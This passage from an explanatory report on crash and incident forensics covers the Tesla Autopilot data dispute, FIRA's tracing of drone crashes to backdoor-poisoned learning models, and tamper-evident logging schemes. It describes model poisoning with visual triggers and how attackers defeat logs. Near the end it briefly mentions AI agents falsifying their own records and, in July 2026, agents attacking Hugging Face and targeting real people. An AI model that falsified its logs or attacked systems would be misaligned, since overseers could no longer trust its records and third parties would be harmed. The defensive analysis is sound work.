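| Pedestrian, in the video | 116 ft | 1.3 s | 10.9 m/s² |

At 350 feet, the car could have stopped with ordinary firm braking. At 170 feet, it would have had to brake hard at once, and at 116 feet it was probably too late to stop. The plaintiffs' case is therefore much stronger if they are right about the radar.

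Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The detection distances don't establish this, since a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered 136 of the 170 feet before braking. But an attentive driver might have noticed that the road was ending long before the car detected the obstacles. The plaintiffs' lawyer used the same video to argue that the car should have warned McGee about the end of the road.

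### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot from the start by steering the police away from the file, trying to delete the copy on its servers, and later trying to overwrite the one in the car. Their best evidence about the servers was testimony from a software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy there.

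Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In court, Tesla said it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake, and that it had no reason to hide data that helped its defence. The last argument seems weak because Tesla made it after the plaintiffs had the data. The fact that the file survived on Tesla's servers is some evidence against deliberate destruction, although someone could have tried to delete it and failed.

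In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld or destroyed data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the snapshot. She refused to decide the case in the plaintiffs' favour, or even to rule that Autopilot was defective, partly because they now had everything they had asked for, with three months left before the trial. They were fortunate that nothing had overwritten the file in the car.

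In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total.

Tesla (2025) then asked for a new trial, partly because of the dispute over the data. Three witnesses had testified only about that dispute. According to Tesla, Bloom had ruled that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that this handling showed "consciousness of guilt". One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. That is only her opinion of the jury's reasoning, but it gives some support to Tesla's complaint.

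Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports Tesla on behalf of several business groups. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

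### What custody requires

The Florida police had the Autopilot computer locked away for years but could not read it, while Tesla had a readable copy and did not produce it. An investigator needs a complete copy of the data outside the manufacturer's control, made before anyone has reason to edit or lose it. If the car had sent its snapshot to an independent body as well as to Tesla, an error in Tesla's index would not have mattered. Even with just a copy of the acknowledgement and checksum, the police would have known in 2019 that the file existed and that Tesla had received it. The San Francisco police could similarly have required a full download before releasing the taxi.

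Deletions also need their own record of who deleted what, when and why, and the people who can delete the file must not be able to change that record. The car's memory showed that the car had unlinked its copy after the upload, as was routine. But the court had only an employee's view of what had probably happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Without better evidence, Bloom could not tell whether that deletion was a careless mistake or an attempt to destroy evidence.

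A complete copy is also of little use if nobody outside the company can read it. The plaintiffs complained that Tesla had deliberately produced some of its data in an "unsearchable and unusable format", but Bloom did not find that this was deliberate. In a separate lawsuit over another fatal crash, a Florida state court judge found that Tesla had disregarded the court's orders wilfully or deliberately. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Tesla repeatedly failed to produce records of its vehicle tests, then supplied them in a form that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". The final delivery ran to 123,000 pages and came nearly two years after the first court order, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

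Investigators usually need an explanation of vehicle data as well as the data itself, as they did in Tempe. To interpret a snapshot, an investigator would need the software that turns the files into an augmented video and a description of each data field.

### Why manufacturers want to keep control

Privacy is one reason to limit who sees crash footage, which can show people being injured or killed and may identify bystanders. Cruise told the contractor to bring in the phone with the photos instead of uploading them to the usual channel, which the contractor believed was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted to show the media only four seconds of video, to avoid showing her "traumatic" injuries. Privacy is a reasonable argument for keeping footage off the news, but it doesn't justify failing to mention in a confidential briefing or a written report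 that the car dragged her.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The published version of Exponent's report conceals even the number of cameras on the taxi. Smith accepts that some of the hidden details might interest competitors, but thinks the secrecy is a poor way for a company to earn trust after it has already withheld information. A court can protect real secrets by allowing only the parties' experts to see them.

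The strongest practical reason for having the manufacturer read the data is that the work takes skill, and an unskilled examiner can destroy the data. But the manufacturer's staff do not always have that skill. The technician who handled the police's evidence testified that he had never before been asked to extract data from an Autopilot computer. Tesla described the method that recovered the snapshot as "unconventional and untested". Safe recovery depends on whether the examiner is qualified and works from a copy.

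Outside experts may find it harder to recover crash data in future. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to the data, and that he could not recover it if the same crash happened today. Stronger protection may keep thieves and snoopers out of a car's computer, but it would leave crash victims more dependent on Tesla to search its servers.

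## Tracing a drone crash to a poisoned learning module

The cars in the Cruise and Tesla cases recorded their crashes accurately, and the disputes were over who could see the records. An attacker inside a control system can make its records false from the start. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It attacked industrial control systems and probably damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. While the centrifuges ran abnormally, the compromised system showed their operators normal readings. Anyone who later relied on a log of those readings would have found nothing wrong.

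An attacker can also compromise a module without altering its software. Some drones carry an image-recognition model that keeps adjusting itself during flight, which is called *online learning*. An attacker who influences what the camera captures can *poison* the model, causing it to learn a false association. The poisoned model may have a *backdoor*, so that it works normally until a particular visual pattern, the *trigger*, comes into view. *FIRA*, a paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, proposes a method for tracing a crash to a model poisoned in this way.

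### What the ground station lacks

The method is meant for drones that burn, sink or come down in hostile territory, where nobody can recover the onboard computer. The ground station still has a copy of the model from before takeoff, but that copy is clean. The drone cannot simply send the updated model home, because a long-range radio link typically carries only 0.25 to 5 megabits per second. One layer of the model that Huang and colleagues used contains 960 groups of 1,440 weights, the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns. At 4 bytes per weight, that layer alone takes up

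960 × 1,440 × 4 ≈ 5.5 million bytes, or 44 megabits.

Sending it would take about 9 seconds over the fastest of these links and nearly three minutes over the slowest, and the model may update itself every second.

The link is also too slow to carry the camera's video. Only a few of the decisions the model makes throughout the mission matter to the crash, and investigators have to find them without the images the model was responding to.

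### How FIRA works

Before the flight, FIRA builds a *causal graph* of the drone's software, in which an arrow from one module to another means that the first module's output can affect the second. The arrows are hard to find because drone modules often communicate indirectly. A module publishes messages under a named topic, and any other module can subscribe to that topic, so the sender's code does not show which modules receive them. FIRA does not need the source code. It searches the compiled program for the instructions that publish or subscribe, then links each sender to the modules that subscribe to its topic.

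FIRA then adds the learning model to the graph. A graph with an entry for every neuron would be unmanageable, so FIRA combines neurons that detect related visual features into *neuron groups*. It runs test images through the model and measures how much each group contributes to each possible answer. Finally, it connects the camera's topic to the model's first layer, and the last layer to the topics that carry the model's commands.

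During the flight, a monitoring library on the drone chooses which module events to send. The interval T between a module's reports is proportional to

T_base / (w × (1 + ΔD)),

where T_base is the module's normal interval, ΔD is how fast its readings are changing, and w is its number of connections divided by that of the best-connected module. In one example the best-connected module has 92 connections. The commander module has 20, so its w is 0.22. The battery module has only 2, so its w is 0.02 and it reports a tenth as often, other things being equal. That is an odd priority for a crash investigation, since a dead battery is an ordinary reason for a drone to fall, although the drone would report the battery more often if its readings began to change quickly. (The published formula also multiplies T by the bandwidth, which would make a drone with a faster link report less often. This is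 presumably a mistake.)

The drone uses the remaining bandwidth to send updated neuron groups, starting with the most influential.

After the crash, FIRA looks for when motor power first went outside its normal limits. It uses the graph to find which modules send data to the motors, keeps those that recorded an event just before that moment, and repeats the search from each of them. In one illustration, motor power becomes abnormal at 02:01:38, and the trace leads back over three seconds, through a command from the learning model, to a camera image.

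If the model is in the chain, FIRA copies the last neuron groups received before the crash into the ground station's clean model. Investigators can then scan this partial reconstruction for backdoors with an existing program.

### A failed landing

In one simulated crash, a drone was looking for its landing pad. Its model sorted camera images into ten classes, including class 9 for "no landing pad". The poisoned model put an image with no pad into class 6, which means a pad is present, and the drone flew to the wrong place.

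FIRA had found 400 modules in the drone's software. The researchers counted 395 from the source code; the other five were templates that never ran. Only 121 modules were active on this mission, and the trace reduced them to a short chain:

camera → message channel → learning model → attitude controller → rate controller → motors

Huang and colleagues ran the investigation at three bandwidths. The last column shows how often the trigger fooled the reconstructed model in tests.

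| Bandwidth (megabits per second) | Neuron groups received, of 960 | Classes flagged as poisoned | Fooled by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 2, 4 | 13.6% |
| 0.6 | 230 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 20.8% |
| 1.0 | 320 | 1 to 6 | 24.0% |
| Unlimited | 960 | Not given | 82.0% |

At the lowest bandwidth, FIRA correctly reported that the model was poisoned but missed class 6, the one that had caused the crash. At the higher bandwidths it found class 6 along with several others.

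The reconstruction reproduces the poisoned model poorly. The trigger fooled the model in 82% of tests when it had every neuron group, but in at most 24% when it had only the groups that the drone could send. That lower rate can be enough to reveal the backdoor, but the reconstructed model might not repeat the drone's decision even if investigators had the last camera image.

The chain is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was steering the drone and would have been in the chain whether its decision was right or wrong. The case against the model therefore depends on the backdoor scan, which can show that the model had a backdoor but not that the trigger was in view just before the crash. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends treating such scans as indicators, not automatic proof of cause. It also allows that a model may have done harm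 while working as intended, without any attack.

Replaying the crash with one thing changed is a better test of cause. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) describes a delivery drone that crashed while turning sharply in strong wind, days after an attacker had changed one of its control settings. The paper's system records the effects of wind and other disturbances, then recreates the flight in a simulator with individual changes undone. If undoing a change prevents the crash, that change was a cause. FIRA has no equivalent step. However, Choi and colleagues assume that investigators can recover the vehicle and its logs.

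### What the 48 crashes tested

Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on 48 simulated crashes of one type of four-rotor drone. They flew four missions (landing, avoiding obstacles, navigating and following a target) with each of four versions of the control software, two from PX4 and two from ArduPilot, both widely used open-source autopilots. They investigated each of these 16 combinations at three bandwidths, which makes 48 cases. The tests covered only four learning models, so the cases are much less varied than they seem.

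FIRA identified the cause in 46 of the 48 cases (95.8%). It detected some poisoning in 47 and found every poisoned class in 35. Besides the failed landing, it missed one target-following crash. Too little data does not fully explain that miss, because the scan found the backdoor with about 70 neuron groups and with about 150, but not with about 100. According to Huang and colleagues, the additional groups behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning in the others. Investigators could guard against this by repeating the scan with different numbers of groups.

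A more serious limitation is that every one of the 48 crashes involved a poisoned model. A program that blamed poisoning every time would have scored 100%. The results therefore do not show how often FIRA would blame a poisoned model for a crash with another cause, and investigators need that rate to interpret a positive finding. Suppose that poisoning causes 1 in 100 crashes, and that FIRA wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. The chance that a positive finding is correct would then be

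(0.958 × 0.01) / (0.958 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%.

Both rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the missing figure. Georgia Tech's news release *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* states that FIRA distinguished cyberattacks from environmental and mechanical problems in tests. None of the 48 crashes in the paper had an environmental or mechanical cause.

The paper does not compare FIRA's results with those of any rival tool. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier methods need access to the wreck. One of these is MAYDAY, which Kim, Kim and colleagues used in *From Control Model to Program* (2020) to trace ten drone accidents to bugs in ArduPilot. Like FIRA, MAYDAY works backwards through a graph of dependencies, but it needs complete logs from the drone, so it could not have investigated a drone that nobody recovered. Huang and colleagues could still have tested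 simpler versions of their own method. For example, sending randomly chosen neuron groups would have shown how much the ranking helps.

They report no visible increase in processor use, and memory use within 0.5% of normal. But the simulated drone's software ran on a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory, so these figures are weak evidence of the load on a real drone. They also report that sending 70 neuron groups at 0.1 megabits per second took 1.8 seconds. By their own count, those groups contain about 100,000 weights, or 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds to send uncompressed. They don't explain the difference. They also describe the same target-following crash in two ways, once with 413 modules and 70 neuron groups and once with 400 modules and 50 groups.

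A real drone may also lose many of the events that FIRA needs. Choi and colleagues found that 85.6% of log events were missing from a real flight with detailed logging switched on, because the processor was too slow. FIRA ignores any branch of the graph with no recent events, so a gap in the log could remove the true cause from the investigation. *SDVDiag* (2025), a diagnostic system for connected vehicles, instead removes branches whose services showed no anomalies, which would discard a module that failed without any visible sign. The system that Seegers and colleagues built for mining trucks lets its AI analysts add a connection that the original event chain missed, as long as they label it as inferred.

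The team's *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026) describes the data they released so others could check the work. The data cover only the landing model and one version of PX4, and include no real accidents.

### What FIRA has to trust

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can influence what the drone's sensors detect, but cannot run code on the drone, change its logs, interfere with the radio link or break into the ground station. If any of the last four assumptions fails, so may the reconstruction:

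| Trusted part | What could happen if an attacker controlled it |
|---|---|
| Drone software, including the monitoring library | The drone sends invented events and clean neuron groups |
| Stored logs | Entries that point to the attack disappear or change |
| Radio link | Messages go missing or arrive altered, which breaks the chain or creates a false one |
| Ground station | The attacker changes the received data, the original model or the final report |

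An attacker who controlled the drone's software could send normal-looking data to the ground station, much as Stuxnet showed normal readings to plant operators. The ground station would then reconstruct a clean model, and investigators might blame the weather. Cryptographic protection of the log might not help. *Traceable World State* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside checkpoint can produce a new version that is consistent throughout.

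FIRA could also miss an attack that stays within its assumptions about the drone's software. Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, reports a field demonstration in which patterned objects misled drones that were tracking people. An attack like this can fool a model without changing it. FIRA might trace a crash to the model but find no sign of poisoning, and an investigator could wrongly conclude there was no attack.

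Securing the messages between modules does not solve this problem either. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that ROS 2's security features protect messages once they enter the communication system, but do not establish that those messages describe the robot's physical state correctly.

### A recorder that the attacker cannot reach

One way to rely less on the drone's software is to give the recording job to a small, separately protected component. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) do this for drones and other machines in *ARI*, and compare their system to an aircraft's flight recorder. It records how the program runs and when, and a protected part of the processor signs the record. A drone's control program can take more than 3.1 million recordable steps per second, which makes recording everything impractical, so they divide the software into isolated compartments and record the critical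 ones in detail. When they treated the module that keeps the drone stable as critical, the system added 10.7% to the running time on ArduPilot drones, and no task missed its deadline.

Investigators still have to trust the protected part of the processor, its clock, and the recording instructions inserted into the drone's program. The system can help reveal false sensor data by exposing inconsistencies, but it cannot confirm that someone attacked the sensors. If it had recorded the faulty unit on Flight 72, it could have preserved the false angles perfectly without showing that they were false.

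*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) stores logs on a separate device that the main computer can add to but not erase. Before the computer does something that attackers often exploit, such as starting a program, it waits until the device has saved all earlier entries. The device saves other entries within 15 milliseconds. Programs ran 6.3% slower on average. Ahmad and colleagues do not trust anything recorded after an attacker takes over the operating system, so the log may show how the attacker got in but not give a reliable account of what happened next. They designed the device for office computers, and on a drone it could be lost in the crash.

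Protecting more of the drone's software would make some of those later entries trustworthy. *Ringmaster* (2026) describes a test drone whose route planner runs in a protected area of its second computer, separate from the operating system. When the researchers simulated an attacker in control of that operating system, the planner still steered the drone around an obstacle. A recorder in the same area could also keep working, though it would still depend on the sensors.

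Sound can provide an independent record of how a drone moved. In *SOUNDBOOST*, Wang, Yang and colleagues put microphones on a drone and trained a model to estimate its acceleration from the noise of its motors and propellers. Comparing this estimate with the motion sensors' readings exposed every simulated attack on those sensors, with a false alarm rate of 10% in 20 flights. The method also detected 79% of attacks that fed the drone false GPS signals, or 89% when it could also rely on the motion sensors. It assumes that the drone's hardware and software have not been compromised. It would not have explained the failed landing, because the drone flew where the poisoned model sent it and the sound would have matched the motion sensors.

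## Cryptographic protection of logs and what it cannot protect

A separate recorder such as HARDLOG protects a log with extra hardware. Cryptography can make a log on an ordinary computer tamper-evident.

### Hashes and authentication codes

A *hash function* H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, its *hash*. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one character of the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to its input, or to find two inputs with the same hash.

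In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry Mᵢ also covers the hash before it:

Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)

If someone changes entry 1, its hash changes and so does every later hash. An investigator with a reliable copy of the original last hash can recompute the chain and see that the new last hash doesn't match.

Without that copy, the chain gives little protection, because anyone who controls the log can change an entry and recompute all the hashes after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, reports this weakness in the system's own log.

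A *message authentication code* (MAC) takes a secret key and a message and produces a short tag, which nobody can forge without the key. But the machine needs the key to write its log, so an attacker who takes over the machine gets the key too.

### Erasing the key after every entry

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey solved this problem by changing the key after every entry. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. *KYA* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents, credits Bellare and Yee with introducing the basic idea in 1997.

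The machine starts with a secret key A₁, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry it computes

Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)

Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

The logging computer stores the entry with its hash Yᵢ and its tag Zᵢ, then erases the old key Aᵢ. Someone who steals A₄ cannot compute A₃ from it, because each key is a one-way hash of the previous key. The trusted computer still has A₁, so it can calculate every later key and check every tag.

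These formulas follow the simplified version of the scheme that Ma and Tsudik analyze in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. The original also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on Aᵢ and the type of entry, so the trusted computer can let an auditor read only some types. A car maker could use this to show an investigator the braking entries without revealing where the owner had been.

### A five-entry log

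Suppose the delivery robot's braking module keeps a log of this kind. An attacker takes control just after the module has written entry 3 and erased A₃:

```
1   self-test: low clamping force     key A1
2   wheel speed 1.5 m/s               key A2
3   login from unknown address        key A3
    (attacker takes control and finds A4)
4   full brake applied                key A4
5   stop complete                     key A5
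```

The attacker can compute A₅ and all later keys, but none of the earlier ones. The trusted computer later receives the log and checks every tag.

| What the attacker does | Detectable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 1 to "self-test: passed" | Yes | The new hash needs a tag made with A₁ |
| Removes entry 2, or swaps it with entry 3 | Yes | The remaining tags no longer fit the hashes and keys |
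| Replaces entry 3 with something harmless | Yes | The replacement needs a tag made with A₃ |
| Deletes the whole log | Yes | The trusted computer knows that the log was started |
| Deletes entries 3, 4 and 5 | Not from the entries alone | Entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain |
| Writes false entries 4 and 5 | No | The attacker has both keys |
| Rewrites entries 4 and 5 a week later | No | The attacker can keep a copy of A₄ |

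The trusted computer has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that a correct tag on one hash in effect authenticates all the entries before it, so an auditor would need only the last tag checked. Ma and Tsudik found an attack that defeats this shortcut. The attacker changes entry 1, recomputes Y₁ to Y₃, leaves the old tags in place and continues the chain from the new Y₃. The last tag, Z₅, is then correct because the attacker made it with A₅, and only Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ fail to match.

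### Deleting the newest entries

An attacker would particularly want to delete entry 3, which records the break-in. Cutting off the end of a log is called a *truncation attack*. It works because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like a complete, shorter log.

Schneier and Kelsey defend against truncation by having the machine write a special closing entry and then erase its last key. Without A₃, an attacker who cuts the log after entry 2 can neither forge a closing entry as entry 3 nor continue the log from there. A log that stops at entry 2 is therefore suspicious if the robot is still running. But a drone that burned on impact would not have closed its log, so an investigator could not tell whether the crash or an attacker had cut it short.

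Ma and Tsudik propose keeping one running tag that covers all the entries so far. The machine overwrites this tag each time it adds an entry. To cut the log after entry 2 undetected, the attacker would need the tag from when entry 2 was added, which the machine has since overwritten. But a failed check shows only that something has changed, not which entry.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise called Nitro. It keeps a running tag and occasionally saves an encrypted copy, which helps an auditor narrow down where the log was altered. Without the encryption, an attacker could restore an old tag and delete everything logged after it. However, the current tag is held in memory, so it might not survive a crash that cut the power.

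Another defence is to send the latest hash to an outside party at intervals, which is called *anchoring*. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this for robots controlled by language models, and points out that the interval determines how much recent history an attacker could remove unnoticed. If the delivery robot's perception module, with a line every 0.4 seconds, anchored its log once a minute, the attacker could remove up to

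60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 lines.

The paper suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk uses. The outside party also needs to be independent of the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that some cloud logs require users to trust the cloud company, which doesn't help if the company is a party to the dispute. Cruise and Tesla were both in that position.

Modules can also anchor one another's logs by exchanging their latest hashes and recording the ones they receive, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest for machines. If the planning module had recorded Y₃ from the braking module, comparing their logs would reveal that a braking log ending at entry 2 was incomplete.

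All these methods depend on protecting entry 3 before the attacker can reach it. Ordinary loggers queue new entries, which gives an attacker a short *tamper window* to alter them. Nitro closes the window by computing the tag immediately, inside the core of the operating system. The computation must be fast because a busy machine can produce entries faster than a logger can handle them. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of their data, while Nitro lost almost none.

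### Checking a long log with a short proof

An auditor may have to go through millions of entries in a hash chain to check one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a *history tree*. They also assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest from the start. For a company that holds its own crash data, this is more realistic than Schneier and Kelsey's assumption that the machine is trustworthy until someone compromises it.

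The log keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any record changes its hash and all the hashes above it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with four records. The log keeper signs a new root whenever it adds an entry.

Suppose an auditor has the root of an eight-entry log and wants to know whether entry 3 is in it. The log keeper provides the entry and three hashes: h₄ for entry 4, h₁₂ for the first pair, and h₅₆₇₈ for the second half. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃, then calculates

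h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log and unchanged. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's proof was about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries, and it now has seven. The log keeper provides five hashes: h₁₂, h₃, h₄, h₅₆ and h₇. With ∅ for an empty place in the tree, the auditor calculates

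old root = H(H(h₁₂, H(h₃, ∅)), ∅)

new root = H(H(h₁₂, H(h₃, h₄)), H(h₅₆, H(h₇, ∅)))

If both match the signed roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions. A log keeper that had truncated the log and started again could not produce such a proof.

The method works only if someone asks for the proofs. If a log keeper knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries that root covers. It could also show different logs to different auditors, so auditors need to compare the roots they have received.

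History trees can allow entries to be deleted, which matters for vehicles that produce more data than anyone can keep. If the tree includes a mark on each important entry, the log keeper can delete the unmarked entries and prove that it removed nothing else. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, and they report more than 8,000 audits per second. According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses this kind of tree at internet scale.

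### PeerReview: replaying the log

A history tree can show that a module's log is intact, but not whether the module behaved correctly. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) checks behaviour by running the program again.

Their system uses *digital signatures*. Only the signer has the private key needed to make a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. By contrast, two parties who share a MAC key cannot prove to anyone else which of them made a tag.

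Each computer has several others as its *witnesses*. The process works as follows:

1. When computer A sends a message to computer B, it logs the message and attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. B logs the message too, and replies with a signed hash of its own.
2. B passes A's signed hashes to A's witnesses, and A does the same for B.
3. A witness requests A's log and checks that all the signed hashes belong to one chain. This exposes A if it has been keeping one log to show B and another to show someone else.
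4. The witness starts a reference copy of A's program from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log, and compares its outputs with those that A logged.

If the outputs differ, the witness has evidence against A that any other computer can verify. A computer that does not answer is only *suspected* until it replies, because a slow network would look the same.

PeerReview guarantees that if a fault affects a message to a correct computer, at least one faulty computer involved will eventually be exposed or remain under suspicion. A correct computer is never exposed, and any suspicion of it eventually ends. These guarantees require that, for each computer, either it or at least one of its witnesses works correctly. This requirement is weaker than in the ring of mutual tests, where healthy units had to outnumber faulty ones, because a witness's accusation comes with proof.

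PeerReview could distinguish a worn brake from malicious software that ignores stop commands, if the brake controller took part. The two failures would look identical in the delivery robot's own log, but the malicious software could not produce the controller's signed reply to a command it never sent.

#### The need for exact replay

Replay works only if the program is *deterministic*, meaning the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Haeberlen and colleagues deal with random numbers by saving the value that generates them, and with timing by logging when each event occurred. They still had to change 467 lines of the operating system's core to make a file server deterministic.

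This would be harder with a driverless car. The witness would need every camera image and laser scan that the perception module had used, and machine-learning software may not give identical results each time. If a tiny difference in a calculation changed the output, a module that was working correctly could look faulty.

Replay also cannot expose a mistake that the reference copy shares. A reference copy of the Tempe car's software would have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history as the original did, so the witnesses would have found nothing wrong.

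#### What PeerReview costs

Haeberlen and colleagues measured the cost on a file server and a shared email system:

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer an empty request | 0.08 ms | 1.62 ms |
| File server's capacity, two witnesses each | Full | About one third |
| Email traffic per computer, five witnesses each | 18 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

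Most of the delay came from making and checking signatures. A car travelling at 43 mph moves about 3 centimetres during the delay, so it would rarely matter. The loss of capacity is more serious, because each computer has to repeat the work of the computers it witnesses. During short bursts of requests, the file servers recovered almost all of the lost capacity by postponing the checks. A car could also postpone them until it was parked.

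The email system's logs grew by 14.4 megabytes per hour. With the strongest guarantee and up to 10% of computers faulty, the system could grow to about 130 computers before the extra traffic became too much for a home internet connection. If the designers accepted a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault, and the same chance that some computer had only faulty witnesses, it could grow to more than 10,000 computers.

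### Vehicle modules from different suppliers

Hoque and Hasan's *AVGuard* applies hash chains to a driverless car's logs. The framework collects entries from five modules: sensors, perception, localization (working out where the car is), planning and control. It encrypts each entry so that only law enforcement can read it, adds it to a hash chain, and has the manufacturer sign it. At the end of each day it publishes the proofs on the web.

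Hoque and Hasan tested only the perception module, using 12,000 entries made from driving data released by Waymo, a driverless car company. The chain added 32 bytes per entry, or 384 kilobytes in total. They also tried a *Bloom filter*, a compact summary of a set of entries that never rejects a genuine entry but occasionally accepts a false one. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, it needed only 21 kilobytes, but it took longer to create and check. They ran the tests on a laptop, so the times are little help in estimating the load on a car's computers.

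The framework gives less protection against a dishonest manufacturer than Hoque and Hasan claim. They count the manufacturer among the attackers, but assume that the framework can still collect the logs and publish the proofs. A manufacturer with access to the car's records could rewrite the chain and sign it again before publication. If Cruise had published its proofs at midnight after its crash, it would have had two and a half hours to do this.

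AVGuard's entries also leave out much of what an investigator would need. A perception entry counts cars, pedestrians and unidentified objects, but does not track each object over time. In the Tempe crash, such entries could have shown that the system counted no pedestrians, but not that it repeatedly reclassified the same object.

*ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) addresses modules that may falsely record what they sent or received. In its example, a camera module sends a picture of a stop sign to a sign-recognition module from another supplier, and the second module misses the sign. Its log might then be falsified to avoid blame, showing that it received a different picture or none at all.

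ADLP prevents this by making the modules exchange signatures. The camera module sends picture D with a sequence number n and the signature

s = sign(H(n, D)).

The recognition module replies with its own hash of the picture and its own signature, and each module logs both signatures. If the recognition module logged a different picture as the one it received, it would have no valid camera signature for that picture. The camera module also has the signed reply as evidence that the recognition module received the picture. The sequence number stops either module from reusing an old signature. The standard robot recorder that Yu and colleagues tested could not show which messages a module had received, but the signed replies would.

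If a module does not reply, the camera module stops sending it pictures. This penalty gives suppliers a reason to cooperate, but it is risky in a moving car because a module that replied late would also get its next picture late.

Yoon and Shao tested ADLP on a one-tenth-scale self-driving car. Hashing and signing a message took about 3 milliseconds, and the receiving module had to do the same before it could use the data. Processor use rose from 83.2% with ordinary logging to 88.7%, while log volume grew by only 1.1%. The test used 1024-bit RSA signatures, as PeerReview's did. These are too short to be secure today, and longer ones would take more processing.

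ADLP cannot detect when two modules log the same false account of what passed between them, which is a particular risk if they come from the same supplier. Uber had built the Tempe car's whole driving system, so signatures exchanged between its modules would have given investigators little protection against false logs from Uber. Yoon and Shao assume that the log server is trustworthy, so ADLP would still need something like a history tree to protect the stored entries.

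### The difference between integrity and truth

These methods protect the integrity of an entry, meaning that nobody has changed it since the module wrote it, but they do not establish that the entry was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The report's signature would be valid, and a replay would reproduce the report exactly. To find the mistake, an investigator would need another weather station or a satellite image.

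Cryptography cannot protect an accurate sensor reading if an attacker who has compromised the machine can replace the reading before the machine logs it. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes Kelsey's warning that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". The same limit applies to an AI agent that falsifies its own record.

An investigator may not know when an attacker took control of the machine. In the five-entry log, entry 3 records the break-in, but a more careful attacker might have left no such entry. All five tags would still have been correct, and nothing would have shown that the last two entries were false. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker could also log a fake break-in hours after the real one. An investigator who believed it would trust everything the attacker had written in between.

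## AI agent transcripts as evidence in the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, investigators twice had to rely on records that AI agents had partly written. In one case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, targeted real people and a public software project.

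### What a transcript contains

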